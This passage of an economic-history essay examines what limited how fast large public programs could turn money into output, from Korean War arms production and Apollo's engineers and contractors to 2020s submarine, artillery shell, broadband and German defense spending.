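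Gagnon and Rose, in *Why did inflation rise and fall so rapidly?*, think the credibility of the Federal Reserve's commitment to low inflation was important in this episode. If people trusted the central bank, they had less reason to keep raising prices and wages in response to past increases. Money growth explains the calm in prices less easily, because the money supply grew faster in the last nine months of 1951 than in the same months of 1950.

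Taxes were much higher than in most wars. *The Macroeconomic Effects of War Finance in the United States* (Ohanian, 1997) finds that the country paid for the Korean War almost entirely through higher taxes, but for the Second World War mainly by borrowing. In the first quarter of 1951, federal, state and local governments together took in $9.0 billion more than they spent, a surplus equal to 11.4 percent of that quarter's output, though part of it was seasonal.

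The timing of the budget surplus, like that of credit, does not fit well with the fall in prices. Wholesale prices peaked in the quarter with the largest surplus, then fell as the surplus shrank and turned into a deficit. Hickman concludes that government finances added to inflationary pressure after the first quarter, though less than they would have without the tax increases. He thinks the higher taxes slowed the growth of incomes and so made it easier for consumers to save. That is plausible, but hard to test with a single episode.

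The earlier buying waves raised prices in 1950, but they also help explain why prices did not take off again as military spending rose. Businesses had built up large stocks, so for about a year from mid-1951 they added to them more slowly or drew them down, which left more room for military production. Hickman calculates that lower private investment offset more than half of the increase in real government spending between 1951 and 1952, and that slower stockbuilding accounted for the entire fall in investment.

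### Why weapons were late

Weapons arrived late even while prices were stable. Charles E. Wilson, the former head of General Electric who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, reported in July 1951 that the program was 20 percent behind schedule. Time reported that 17 of 64 key military items had been late in the first three months of the year.

The delays were uneven. Aircraft deliveries were roughly on schedule, at about 350 a month compared with 215 a year earlier, and new light tanks had come off the production line three months early. Factories were making so many of the new bazookas that officials ordered cutbacks. Truman had warned in April against getting too far ahead on items that were easy to make.

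That autumn Wilson moved the expected peak in spending from July to October 1952. He blamed the delay mainly on temporary bottlenecks in fabrication and assembly rather than on manpower or raw materials. According to Time, he estimated that deliveries had risen by a third in three months, to $5 billion, and expected them to double within a year. Deliveries stayed fairly close to that pace until at least March 1952.

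The schedule may have been too ambitious. Deliveries of military equipment and construction in the last quarter of 1951 were about three and a half times what they had been a year earlier, but a program growing that fast can still be late if its planners expected even faster growth.

The evidence on machine tools supports Wilson. After the Second World War, the government sold its surplus tools at 15 cents on the dollar, and 34 toolmakers closed for lack of business. Vawter reports that by 1951 the industry supposedly had only a third of the capacity it had at the start of that war. The Office of Defense Mobilization later acknowledged that military production had waited while toolmakers designed new tools and prepared to make them.

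A little money spent before the war might have shortened that wait, though more money for tanks in 1951 could not have shortened it by much. Vawter cites an estimate that spending $10 million a year to maintain government plants in the five years before the war would have saved $200 million to $300 million in repairs.

Wilson's claim about manpower needs a qualification. The country had enough workers overall, and the Council of Economic Advisers found that a lack of manpower had not significantly limited civilian output. But early in 1951, arms manufacturers could not find enough engineers, designers and draftsmen to equip factories for mass production. Vawter explains that the country had enough of these specialists, but many were in the wrong places. National employment figures would not have shown this bottleneck.

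Metals were also scarce. In 1952 the Office of Defense Mobilization expected shortages of many metals to last through the year, and shortages of some, including nickel, to last until 1955 or later. Wilson may still have been right that metal was not the main cause of delay, because the government had brought back the Controlled Materials Plan and supplied military orders first, so much of the shortage fell on civilian industry. Car production dropped from an annual rate of 6.7 million in late 1950 to 4.4 million a year later, and just over 100,000 people in Detroit were out of work. Weaker demand for cars caused some of this decline, so the weapons program was not responsible for all of it.

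Design work also slowed production of the newest aircraft. Some electronic equipment took so long to produce that manufacturers started on it before engineers had finished designing the plane. The services could have had more planes sooner by ordering older models, but those might soon have been obsolete.

### The decision to stretch out the program

By 1952 the government was planning to slow the build-up. The Office of Defense Mobilization expected deliveries and construction to reach about $3.5 billion a month toward the middle of 1953. Total spending on the program would level off at the end of 1952 and stay level for at least two years.

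The reasoning was mainly strategic. The United States did not know when, or whether, it would have to fight the Soviet Union. If it built the weapons then available as fast as possible, it might have a large stock of outdated ones when war came. Officials chose moderate production, continued research and factories that could expand quickly. Most plants would run one shift, so they could add two more in a full-scale war. The Air Force scheduled a peak of 21 million pounds of airframes a month, about a quarter of the 86 million it thought such a war would require.

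By January 1953 the Army had equipped most of its tank and truck plants and reached high rates of output, according to Vawter. It could have finished its orders quickly, but then production lines would have closed. The stretch-out spread deliveries over a longer period, so the Army could keep more lines open and ready to expand. Steadier orders would also help toolmakers, whose backlog was already starting to shrink.

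The Office of Defense Mobilization maintained that the economy could support a larger program if the military needed one and the public would pay for it. If so, the main limit on tank production had shifted from the factories' shortage of tools to the number of tanks the Army chose to order. In early 1951 another billion dollars would have bought few extra tanks by the end of the year, but by 1953 the Army could probably have had more within months by paying for extra shifts.

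One reason to be cautious about this official account is that a longer schedule also made late programs look less late. Truman admitted in his 1952 budget message that some newer aircraft, and weapons not yet in production, would still be below their peak production rates in mid-1953. Technical delays probably mattered as much as strategy for these aircraft and weapons.

Money may also have been a reason for slowing the program. Truman had asked Congress for at least $10 billion in new taxes in 1951 and received little more than half of that. He expected a deficit of $14.4 billion in fiscal 1953 without further tax increases, and a slower program would reduce the amount the government had to raise in any one year.

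An order could have an unspent balance either because the Army had deliberately stretched it out or because the plant was waiting for machine tools. To tell which, an auditor in 1953 would have had to find out whether the tank plants were running one shift or three.

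## Skilled people and contractors as the limit: Apollo

Early in 1951, American arms makers had enough workers overall but too few engineers, designers and draftsmen to equip their factories. Ten years later, President Kennedy asked the country to land a person on the moon by the end of the decade. The program that followed, Apollo, depended even more on such people. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which ran it, was then less than three years old.

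### Why experienced people are hard to add

A program reaches a skilled-labor ceiling when it has money to hire more people but they would add little useful work before its deadline. A new engineer, unlike a new ton of steel, is usually less useful on arrival than those already there. Training an engineer takes years, and even a trained one has to learn an unfamiliar project from people who already know it, which takes up their time.

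Suppose a contractor has 100 experienced engineers and hires 100 more. In the first year, each newcomer does a fifth of an experienced engineer's work but takes up a quarter of an experienced colleague's time. Output is 100 − 25 + 20 = 95 engineer-years, less than if the firm had hired nobody. In the second year, each newcomer does 70 percent of an experienced engineer's work and takes up only 5 percent of a colleague's time, so output is 100 − 5 + 70 = 165. Over two years the firm gets 260 engineer-years of work instead of 200, but if the job is due in one year, hiring delays it.

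Training also limits how fast a firm can grow. If each experienced engineer can train one newcomer a year, the firm can at most double each year, so growing eightfold takes at least three years, whatever the budget. A crash AI program that relied on a small number of experienced researchers would have the same problem.

A firm's organization can also limit how much it builds. Engineers designing a fuel tank need to know the shape of the parts around it, and somebody has to tell them when that shape changes. If nobody does, even a firm with capable engineers can spend its whole budget on parts that don't fit together.

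### Money and staff, 1960 to 1968

*NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) contains the agency's accounts and its estimates of how many people worked for it. The staff counts are for June 30, when the fiscal year ended. The uncommitted column is a running total of appropriations minus obligations since fiscal 1959.

| Fiscal year | Appropriated ($ billion) | Obligated ($ billion) | Paid out ($ billion) | Uncommitted at year's end ($ billion) | NASA employees | Contractor employees | Scientists and engineers (both) |
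|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 10,800 |
| 1961 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 17,500 | 57,500 | 18,400 |
| 1962 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 1.26 | 0.26 | 23,700 | 115,500 | 33,200 |
| 1963 | 3.67 | 3.45 | 2.55 | 0.49 | 29,900 | 218,400 | 59,200 |
| 1964 | 5.10 | 4.86 | 4.17 | 0.72 | 32,500 | 347,100 | 81,200 |
| 1965 | 5.25 | 5.50 | 5.09 | 0.47 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 86,100 |
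| 1966 | 5.18 | 5.35 | 5.93 | 0.30 | 36,000 | 360,000 | 91,700 |
| 1967 | 4.97 | 5.01 | 5.43 | 0.25 | 36,200 | 272,900 | 79,300 |
| 1968 | 4.59 | 4.52 | 4.72 | 0.32 | 35,000 | 211,200 | 65,100 |

The data book shows that the rise from 36,500 to 376,700 contractor employees covers all of NASA's work, although *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a chapter of NASA history, describes them all as working on Apollo. Manned space flight, which included programs besides Apollo, accounted for about 69 percent of NASA and contractor jobs in mid-1965, or about 285,000. About a fifth of all the jobs were at firms that supplied materials, so the number of people who designed and built spacecraft was even smaller.

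NASA signed contracts almost as fast as Congress voted the money. From fiscal 1960 to fiscal 1964 its obligations equaled 93 to 95 percent of appropriations each year, and in the next three years they exceeded appropriations as it used up earlier funds. Most of the uncommitted balance in 1964 was for construction. NASA committed only 38 percent of that year's planned construction money in the first year, compared with 97 percent of the research and development money for manned space flight. Neither kind of money expired, so NASA could legally carry over the balance.

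The unspent balance, which includes money already under contract, peaked at $3.3 billion in June 1965. That was less than eight months of payments at that year's rate. In 1944, by comparison, the Army Air Forces' payments had run about two years behind appropriations. By December 1965 two of Apollo's main components were more than a year behind schedule, even though the accounts suggested that contractors were keeping up.

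This didn't show up in NASA's accounts because of how the agency paid its contractors. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which reimburse a firm's costs and add a set fee, made up 83 percent of the value of NASA's awards in fiscal 1961, though contracts with incentives for good performance later replaced many of them. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays for an engineer's hours whether or not they lead to a working rocket. A shortage of skill therefore shows up in late deliveries and rising costs, while the money is still spent on schedule.

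NASA's own staff had to supervise all this. The number of contractor employees per NASA employee rose from fewer than 4 in 1960 to 11 in 1965. According to *The Program Management Concept*, procurement actions, such as contract awards and changes, rose from about 44,000 to almost 300,000 over the same period, or from about 4 to 9 per NASA employee. Van Nimmen and colleagues write that the switch to large-scale contracting "caused a serious overload in administration."

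Many of the supervisors were new as well. According to *Personnel Growth*, the group that managed the manned spacecraft, which became the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, grew from 354 scientists and engineers in June 1961 to 1,514 two years later, so at least three quarters of those there in 1963 had been there for less than two years. *Organizing for Exploration* suggests more continuity, reporting that just over 80 percent of NASA's technical core in the 1960s and 1970s carried the experience of working with the older organizations that formed the agency. This may refer more to the groups people joined than to their own careers, because NASA had only 5,800 scientists and engineers in mid-1961 and 14,300 five years later.

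NASA sometimes brought in skilled people before it knew what it wanted from them. It hired General Electric to help fit the spacecraft and rockets together, but *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that the company's role stayed unclear for some time. In August 1962, General Electric officials complained that NASA's people had little understanding of the company's job, and the same month the company moved 15 engineers to Houston.

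### The $400 million request

In April 1961, a month before Kennedy's speech, NASA was aiming for a moon landing in 1969 or 1970. A congressman asked Robert Seamans, the agency's associate administrator, whether more money and manpower could bring the landing forward to 1967. Seamans said it would take greatly increased funding but that the goal "may very well be achievable," according to NASA's *The Kennedy Challenge*. He evidently thought money was an important limit at the time.

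Eighteen months later, in October 1962, Seamans gave a different answer and refused to ask Congress for more money. The target date was now late 1967, and Brainerd Holmes, who ran manned space flight, wanted another $400 million for fiscal 1963 to move it to 1966. That was about 11 percent of NASA's appropriation for the year and about a third of what the agency committed to Apollo.

Kennedy was interested in an earlier landing and met with NASA's leaders on November 21. In a letter nine days later, as *Chariots for Apollo* summarizes it, NASA administrator James Webb said existing funds were enough for a vigorous program aimed at late 1967. He opposed taking the $400 million from space science, and said his officials worried that asking Congress for it could endanger later appropriations and expose NASA to charges of cost overruns and poor management.

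Seamans (2005), in *Project Apollo The Tough Decisions*, adds a reason closer to a limit on supply. He recalls that he, Webb and deputy administrator Hugh Dryden expected Congress to balk, and also doubted that NASA could "efficiently sustain still further growth." Contractor employment had doubled in the year to June 1962 and was on course to nearly double again.

Seamans was defending his own decision more than forty years later, and the reasons in the summary of Webb's letter were mostly political. Holmes, who was closest to the work, believed another $400 million would gain a year. So the episode is good evidence that NASA's leaders thought the agency was growing about as fast as it could, but it doesn't show that the extra money would have been useless.

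Later events make Holmes's date look optimistic. The spacecraft and one stage of the rocket had fallen badly behind schedule long before astronauts landed in July 1969. Unless extra money in 1962 had also prevented those delays, it would only have let other parts of the program finish earlier and wait for those two.

Webb had also protected Apollo against cuts. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* recounts that NASA first estimated a cost of about $20 billion through the end of the decade, and that Webb then raised the estimates so that the program could survive without getting all the money it requested. In 1963 he projected NASA's total funding through 1970 at more than $35 billion. Apollo cost nearly $20 billion in the end.

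Congress cut NASA's request for fiscal 1964 by $612 million, or 10.7 percent. NASA committed nearly all of its fiscal 1964 research and development money for manned flight before the year ended, so it could probably have placed more contracts with a larger budget. Whether those contracts would have led to an earlier landing depends on what the contractors could have done with the money.

### Gemini runs short of money

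While Webb was turning down more money for Apollo, a lack of money was slowing Gemini, another NASA program. Its two-person flights were meant partly to practice rendezvous, the meeting of two spacecraft in orbit, which Apollo would need. *Reprogramming Gemini* describes how the program's managers cut their plans in the autumn of 1962 to fit a tighter budget.

The cuts affected the spacecraft little. McDonnell, its builder, lowered its estimate from $464 million to about $438 million, partly by buying fewer spare parts and reducing reliability tests. Rocket testing was cut much more, with the new plan allowing 34 engine firings, less than a fifth of the original number. Gemini's managers argued that careful engineering and qualification tests would make the engines reliable with fewer firings, while the Air Force office in charge of the rocket wanted more firings as proof.

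The worst delays threatened the Agena, an unmanned craft that the astronauts would meet in orbit. Lockheed, its builder, was spending $2 million a month in October, but NASA limited it to $650,000 for November. The company protested that its engine supplier could not meet an October 1964 launch date on that budget.

Friedrich Duerr, who managed the Agena for NASA, warned that a budget of $10.3 million for fiscal 1963 could delay the craft by as much as 14 months, but that $12.7 million would keep the delay to five and a half. His estimates come close to giving the result of a marginal test, in which another $2.4 million would have saved up to eight and a half months. Money was clearly the limit, since Lockheed already had the people and the engine supplier and was slowing them down to save cash.

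Duerr's estimate may have been too pessimistic. In late November, Lockheed and NASA agreed on a plan that kept the $10.3 million limit, and they expected a delay of only four months. The plan also cut the Agena program's estimated total cost from about $77 million to $44 million, mainly by reducing testing and slowing work for the rest of the year. But it left less room for problems, and NASA was still deciding whether to keep the Agena. NASA released the full $10.3 million in December, and by February the budget crisis was over.

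### The lunar module

The lunar module, which would carry two astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface, started late because NASA took a long time to decide how to reach the moon. The agency chose only in mid-1962 to leave the main spacecraft in lunar orbit and send down a separate lander. It selected a contractor for the lander that autumn, about a year after choosing one for the main spacecraft.

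*Chariots for Apollo* concludes that the lander was potentially the "pacing item," the part that would determine the date of the landing, and that money was not the major concern at that point. Managers in Houston still needed to know when funds for the lander would arrive, but the program had a budget for it. *Funding*, an appendix to a history of the Apollo spacecraft, lists $123.1 million for the lander in fiscal 1963, compared with $345 million for the main spacecraft.

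The lander's late start was an ordinary delay rather than a shortage. More money in late 1962 could not have restored the year lost before NASA decided it needed a lander, though it might have helped the contractor catch up later. In December 1968 the first lander meant to carry a crew was still not ready, which was part of the reason NASA sent Apollo 8 around the moon without one.

### North American and the Phillips review

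The best evidence that contractors set Apollo's pace comes from North American Aviation. The company was building the main spacecraft (the command and service modules) and the S-II, the second stage of the Saturn V moon rocket. In late 1965 Major General Samuel Phillips, Apollo's program director, took a team to the company to find out why both were late and over budget.

The *Phillips Report* (1965) found that deliveries of the first two S-II flight stages had slipped by more than a year. North American had rescheduled the first firing of a complete stage five times. Its cost estimate for ten stages had more than tripled, even though NASA had reduced the amount of hardware. The first crewed spacecraft was also more than a year late, and NASA had already dropped seven test and flight spacecraft from an earlier series, partly to relieve the schedule.

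Phillips thought the division had too many people, and that the two programs "can be done, and done better, with fewer people." Many departments shared the engineering and manufacturing work, and each set its own tasks, schedules and budget. The two program managers directly controlled less than half of the labor on their programs. Late and incorrect drawings held up the factory, and poor workmanship created repair work.

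North American delivered one S-II test stage with about 21,000 hours of work still to do, partly because parts were missing. By December 1965 the remaining work had grown to more than 50,000 hours. More workers could have put in those hours, but many would have been correcting work the company had already charged to NASA.

George Mueller, who had replaced Holmes as head of manned space flight, sent the company the findings with a letter complaining that it had spent four and a half years and more than half a billion dollars on the S-II without firing a stage with flight systems. He advised it to concentrate its technical talent on the two programs and remove people who were not contributing, especially senior ones. So Mueller saw a shortage of competent people, but he thought the company should solve it by making better use of its best people.

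Phillips's team were government officials who worked on these programs, and they had a reason to blame the contractor. NASA had reorganized the whole Apollo schedule while the work was under way, and the team conceded in its report that the agency and the company had not agreed on some support tasks. The S-II also had hard welding and insulation problems that would have taken time even at a well-run firm. Still, the evidence of repeated slips and rising estimates does not depend on the team's opinion of the managers.

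If Phillips was right, North American could not coordinate the engineers it had in 1965, and spending more to hire others might not have helped or might even have slowed the work. Better management could improve coordination, but not immediately. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, almost two years after the review. A fire that January had killed three astronauts in a North American spacecraft on the launch pad and set the program back further.

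### Which limit held, and when

The evidence points to different limits in different parts of the program.

| Period | Part of the program | Most likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1961 | The landing as a whole | Money: Seamans thought much more of it might save two or three years |
| Autumn 1962 | Gemini's Agena | Money: contractors slowed work to save cash |
| Autumn 1962 | Apollo as a whole | Disputed: Holmes wanted more money, while Seamans doubted NASA could grow faster |
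| 1962–63 | Lunar module | A late decision, followed by time to build |
| 1964–65 | Main spacecraft and S-II | The contractor's management and technical problems |

The number of people was probably not Apollo's main limit in the last years before the landing. Contractor employment peaked in 1965 and had fallen 44 percent by June 1968, more than a year before the landing. Some of that decline was normal because Apollo was moving from development to flights. Congress also cut NASA's request for fiscal 1968 by 10 percent, so the agency may have let some people go sooner than it wanted.

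### Where the engineers came from

The number of scientists and engineers working for NASA and its contractors rose from 18,400 in mid-1961 to 86,100 in mid-1965. Hardly any of the additional 67,700 could have gone to college because of Apollo, since a student who began a four-year engineering degree after Kennedy's speech would have graduated in 1965, when employment was already at 94 percent of its peak. Nearly all of the additional staff must have been new graduates whom other employers could have hired, or have come from other jobs or other projects at the same firms.

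Training engineers takes years, but NASA could expand quickly because it drew them from other work. A single employer can outbid others for engineers even when the country as a whole has no more of them, just as a navy can outbid power companies for turbines. Some transfers may have done other employers little harm, for example if a firm moved engineers from a weapons project that was ending. The employment figures don't show how many engineers came that way.

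If engineers are scarce across the whole country, government money raises their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested this with wages from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. He found that federal research spending raised wages significantly, especially in fields close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research and development spending goes to pay, and he argues that the supply of researchers responds little to higher wages.

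Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of the effect of research policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they count higher pay as more research. A program credited with 100 units of extra research would then have produced about 67 to 77. He also argues that government funding crowds out private research, since firms that receive no federal money have to pay the higher wages too.

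Differences between fields support his explanation. According to the column *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, he found a major effect on pay in aeronautical, electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineering. Engineers in fields with few ties to defense, such as civil, chemical, industrial and mining engineering, saw no such gains. A general rise in demand for engineers would probably have raised pay in all these fields.

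His result is an average across government research spending, so it does not measure how much of Apollo's budget went into higher pay. Wages can also rise because people work longer hours or because a field attracts more capable people, and in those cases the government gets more or better work for the extra money. Higher pay may also draw more students into engineering, which would increase the supply of engineers after several years. That increase would have come too late for most of Apollo's hiring, but soon enough to help a program that lasted twenty years.

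A government could also pay to train more people. Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001) suggests that subsidizing demand for research may have had little effect where policy did not also expand the supply of scientists and engineers.

Public research looks better when its effects are measured over longer periods. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied major postwar changes in research appropriations at five federal agencies and found that more nondefense funding led to more innovation and, in the long run, higher business productivity. The implied returns were 140 to 210 percent. This is compatible with Goolsbee's finding, because research can be worth far more than it costs even if part of the money goes into higher pay. But long-run returns do little for a government with a deadline,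 which has to staff its program mostly with people who are already trained.

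## Absorptive capacity in public programs of the 2020s

In the 1960s NASA signed contracts almost as fast as Congress voted the money, so most of Apollo's delays came later, at the contractors. Several programs of the 2020s have been delayed for years before a contractor could start work. Absorptive capacity therefore has two parts. Industrial capacity is what firms can make by a given date with the plants, materials and workers they can get. Administrative capacity is what public offices can approve, put under contract and supervise by that date.

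Suppose a government votes 100 for a program and pays on delivery. If its officials can sign contracts for only 60 while industry could fill 80, the program delivers 60. Hiring more contracting officers or simplifying the rules could raise that to 80. If officials can sign for 80 but industry can fill only 60, the program still delivers 60, and new plants might raise that but more officials would not. The accounts show 40 unspent in both cases, but the value of signed contracts is 60 in the first and 80 in the second.

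According to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026), shortages of materials, components and skilled staff can make it hard to use the funds for European rearmament, and the European Commission department that runs the main EU defense programs is small. The department had 286 staff in January 2026, up from 209 in 2023, while the EU had allocated €11.3 billion to defense programs for 2021–27 and planned up to €150 billion in loans to member states.

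The five programs examined here are American attack submarines, artillery shells, American rural broadband, Germany's defense fund and American subsidies for chip factories. These cases cannot show how often public programs stall or which kind of limit is more common, because all are large and well known, and auditors tend to examine programs in trouble. All five also ran in the years after the pandemic, which disrupted suppliers and hiring, so some of their problems may have had little to do with the size of their budgets.

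### Submarines

Congress funded two Virginia-class attack submarines a year from fiscal 2011 through fiscal 2024, and one in fiscal 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026), the Navy had bought 41 through fiscal 2025 but had only 26 in service at the start of fiscal 2026.

Much of that difference is ordinary time to build. If a boat took six years, a program buying two a year would have 12 under construction even with every yard on schedule. The production rate is better evidence of a shortage. It has been only 1.1 to 1.2 boats a year since 2022, so each year that Congress funds two boats, the backlog grows by 0.8 to 0.9 of a boat, or $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion at about $5.0 billion a boat. The Navy accepted two boats in 2025, both more than three years late, according to *Navy and Coast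 Guard Shipbuilding*, Oakley's (2026) testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO.

For about three years before the pandemic, after a long period of steady orders, the yards built close to 1.9 boats a year. The Navy blames the drop since then on workforce problems, work that fails its first inspection, late supplies and a new, longer version of the submarine. The longer version displaces about 10,200 tons instead of 7,800, so counting boats understates the work. But even if every recent boat had been the longer kind, annual tonnage would still have fallen by about a fifth. The same two yards are also building the much larger Columbia-class missile submarines, which accounts for some of the lost output.

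The Department of Defense has invested more than $10 billion in the shipyards and their suppliers since fiscal 2018. Hiring rose by 41 percent in 2023 and beat its target in 2024, but the Navy told Congress in April 2025 that production had not risen as expected. New welders, like Apollo's new engineers, need time and supervision before they add much. Welders also need parts, and about 70 percent of the critical suppliers are the only source of the parts they make.

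Some of the new workers probably came from other government shipbuilding programs. Yards told GAO that low wages made it hard to keep skilled workers, and the Navy helped pay for raises. One submarine builder said recruitment and retention had already improved. A nearby yard that builds ships for the Coast Guard then lost several workers in two weeks to a yard that had raised its pay.

The main limit here is industrial capacity, but supervision is also weak. Oakley reports that the department does not know how much more money the suppliers and yards will need. GAO asked for the files on the 15 most expensive investments and found monthly updates in only three and quarterly reports in two. The file for a $254 million project at a shipbuilder had neither. The department has still been able to spend the money, but poor supervision makes it hard to find out which investments are producing submarines.

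Congress has meanwhile kept buying submarines. A 2025 budget act provides $4.6 billion to pay for one of the two in the fiscal 2026 request, according to the UK Defence Journal. Another order can do little to increase deliveries in the next few years, though it may encourage suppliers to expand.

### Artillery shells in the United States

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States was making about 14,000 155 mm artillery shells a month. The Army aimed to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025. It spent $4.5 billion on production between the invasion and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026), but in March 2026 it was making only about 36,000 a month.

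Output of 155mm shells rose quickly at first. *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Army announced a rate of 40,000 a month around the summer of 2024 and was still at that rate a year later. In June 2025 the Army's armaments chief still expected to miss the deadline by only a few months (*Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, Defense One, 2025). The lower figure for 2026 comes from the Pentagon's inspector general, who may have counted differently.

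A shell starts as a forged steel body, which another plant fills with explosive and packs. Army Times (2026) reports that the inspector general identified the steel bodies as the limiting factor for reaching the goal. The table gives each plant's monthly figures, taken from Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | Made per month, March 2026 |
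|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The plants made about 10,000 more shell bodies that month than the Army made finished shells. Some of the difference may be bodies on their way to the next plant. But the Army had also missed its goal for filling and packing, so another 10,000 bodies might not have produced 10,000 more shells right away. Steel bodies may not have been the only bottleneck at 36,000 shells, even if they were the bottleneck for reaching 100,000.

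The final stage, filling and packing the shells, looks easier to expand. A new plant in Kansas will be able to fill and pack 12,000 shells a month after a $36 million Army investment, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 a month by December 2027, but that capacity will not help much if there are too few shell bodies to fill.

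The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million. Altman (2026), in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*, quotes the inspector general's account. In November 2022 the Army gave the job to a General Dynamics subsidiary without competition, as an order under an existing contract for the Scranton plant. The company proposed to adapt machines designed for an older shell because they were already available. Officials expected this to be faster than ordering new ones, but knew it was a "high-risk, high-reward" choice. Within seven months the company was missing milestones. The plant opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made any shell bodies that met the specifications.

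The Army had skipped competition to save time, so slow contracting was clearly not the problem. It is harder to say whether the Army chose badly. Officials at Scranton told the inspectors that the company had been slow and had maintained equipment poorly there, but the Army's contracting command replied that nobody had raised concerns with it at the time. The gamble may have been reasonable when the Army made it, even though it failed. However, the Army had staked 30 percent of its target on one unproven process, and in March 2026 it still had no plan for replacing the missing output.

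General Dynamics has since agreed to put in more of its own money, reportedly $200 million, and to replace the machines. The Army now plans to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and another 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028.

American stockpiles have fallen by more than 3.6 million shells since the war began. Even if nobody fired or sold another one, replacing them would take more than eight years at a production rate of 36,000 a month, or three years at 100,000 a month.

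### Artillery shells in Europe

EU factories made 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year in 2022. In March 2023 EU governments set a target of supplying Ukraine with a million within 12 months and reached it in November 2024, eight months late. That total overstates factory output because it included missiles and the plan allowed governments to donate from existing stocks.

European shell production seems to have risen much faster than American production. In February 2026 the EU's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said Europe was making more than two million shells a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). That is at least five times the 2022 level, while American output grew about 2.6 times. The evidence for Europe is weaker, since it comes from the official responsible for the policy rather than from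 an auditor. The European Commission (2025) had also defined the goal as the capacity to make two million, so his figure may include capacity that factories are not using.

Public funding for production capacity probably helped. The European Commission's *Defence* (2023) proposed a €500 million program to expand ammunition production. The program funded gunpowder, explosives and testing as well as shells, so it addressed several bottlenecks. EU governments adopted it under internal market rules, which require only a qualified majority, whereas defense decisions usually need unanimity. European production was also spread over several countries and firms, so one failed factory was less likely to leave output a third short of the target.

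Long contracts are another likely reason. In June 2024 Germany signed a framework agreement worth up to €8.5 billion with the manufacturer Rheinmetall for 155 mm shells. Kubilius evidently thought there were still too few such deals, since he warned that Europe could not greatly expand arms production for Ukraine in the coming years without long-term contracts (Diakonov, 2024, *EU to increase artillery shell production to 2 million in 2025*). He already expected two million shells in 2025, though, so the lack of contracts threatened later growth more than 2025 output.

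### Missiles with and without earlier orders

In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, Loidolt (2025) compares four American missiles. The Army moved quickly to replace all four after 2022, but output grew most for those it had been buying steadily before the war.

| Missile | American orders before the war | Production after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
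| Stinger (anti-aircraft) | None for 18 years | First deliveries expected no earlier than mid-2026 |
| Javelin (anti-tank) | Production line only minimally active | Up 14 percent by 2024 |
| GMLRS (guided rocket) | Over 26,000 in 2017–21, including foreign orders | Up 40 percent by 2024 |
| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot interceptor) | Over 1,000 in 2015–21 | Up more than 100 percent by 2024 |

The Army ordered new Stingers within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022. But some seeker parts were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The maker of the Patriot interceptor had begun expanding its plant in 2019 and finished in late 2022. It already planned to make 500 interceptors a year, so the emergency money contributed less to the 550 it reached than the timing suggests.

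Four missiles are too few to be conclusive, and Loidolt did not choose them at random. The Army may also have kept buying the missiles it most wanted, in which case it would have pushed harder to expand their production anyway. Two years is a short time to judge factories that received money only in 2022. Shell production, which he left out of the comparison, nearly tripled by 2024, so a large increase is sometimes possible for a simpler product. Still, the Stinger clearly shows that fast contracting and ample money can fail to produce a single missile for years.

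### Broadband

The American broadband program had the opposite problem. In November 2021 Congress voted $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to homes that lacked it. By the end of 2024, the program had not connected any homes.

The delay came from the steps that Congress and the Commerce Department required between the vote and the start of construction. The department could not divide the money among the states until another agency published new maps of who lacked service, in November 2022. It announced each state's share in June 2023. Each state then had to write a plan, get it approved, let companies and local governments challenge the map, take bids from internet providers, and submit its choices for a second approval.

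Some of these steps protected the public, since with bad maps the program could have paid companies to build where service already existed. But the steps had to be done in order, so a delay in one held up all the later ones. There may also have been too few crews to lay the cable, but the program had not yet created enough work to test this.

In June 2025 a new administration dropped the program's preference for fiber-optic cable, removed several other conditions and made the states take bids again. This administrative remedy added delay at first, because three states with final approval had to restart the bidding. The new bids were much cheaper, and by early 2026 officials expected about $21 billion to be left over. Much of that money was left over because the program accepted cheaper technology, such as satellite service, not because administration was slow.

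The same 2021 act also provided $14.2 billion to help poorer households pay their internet bills. That program enrolled about 23 million households and ran out of money in the spring of 2024. It was far easier to carry out because it paid for connections that already existed and built on an emergency subsidy that was already running. Still, it shows that the government could spend broadband money quickly when it did not have to approve thousands of construction projects first.

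### Germany's defense fund

Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund to re-equip the German armed forces. Parliament created it in June 2022. The government paid out nothing from it that year and about €5.8 billion in 2023.

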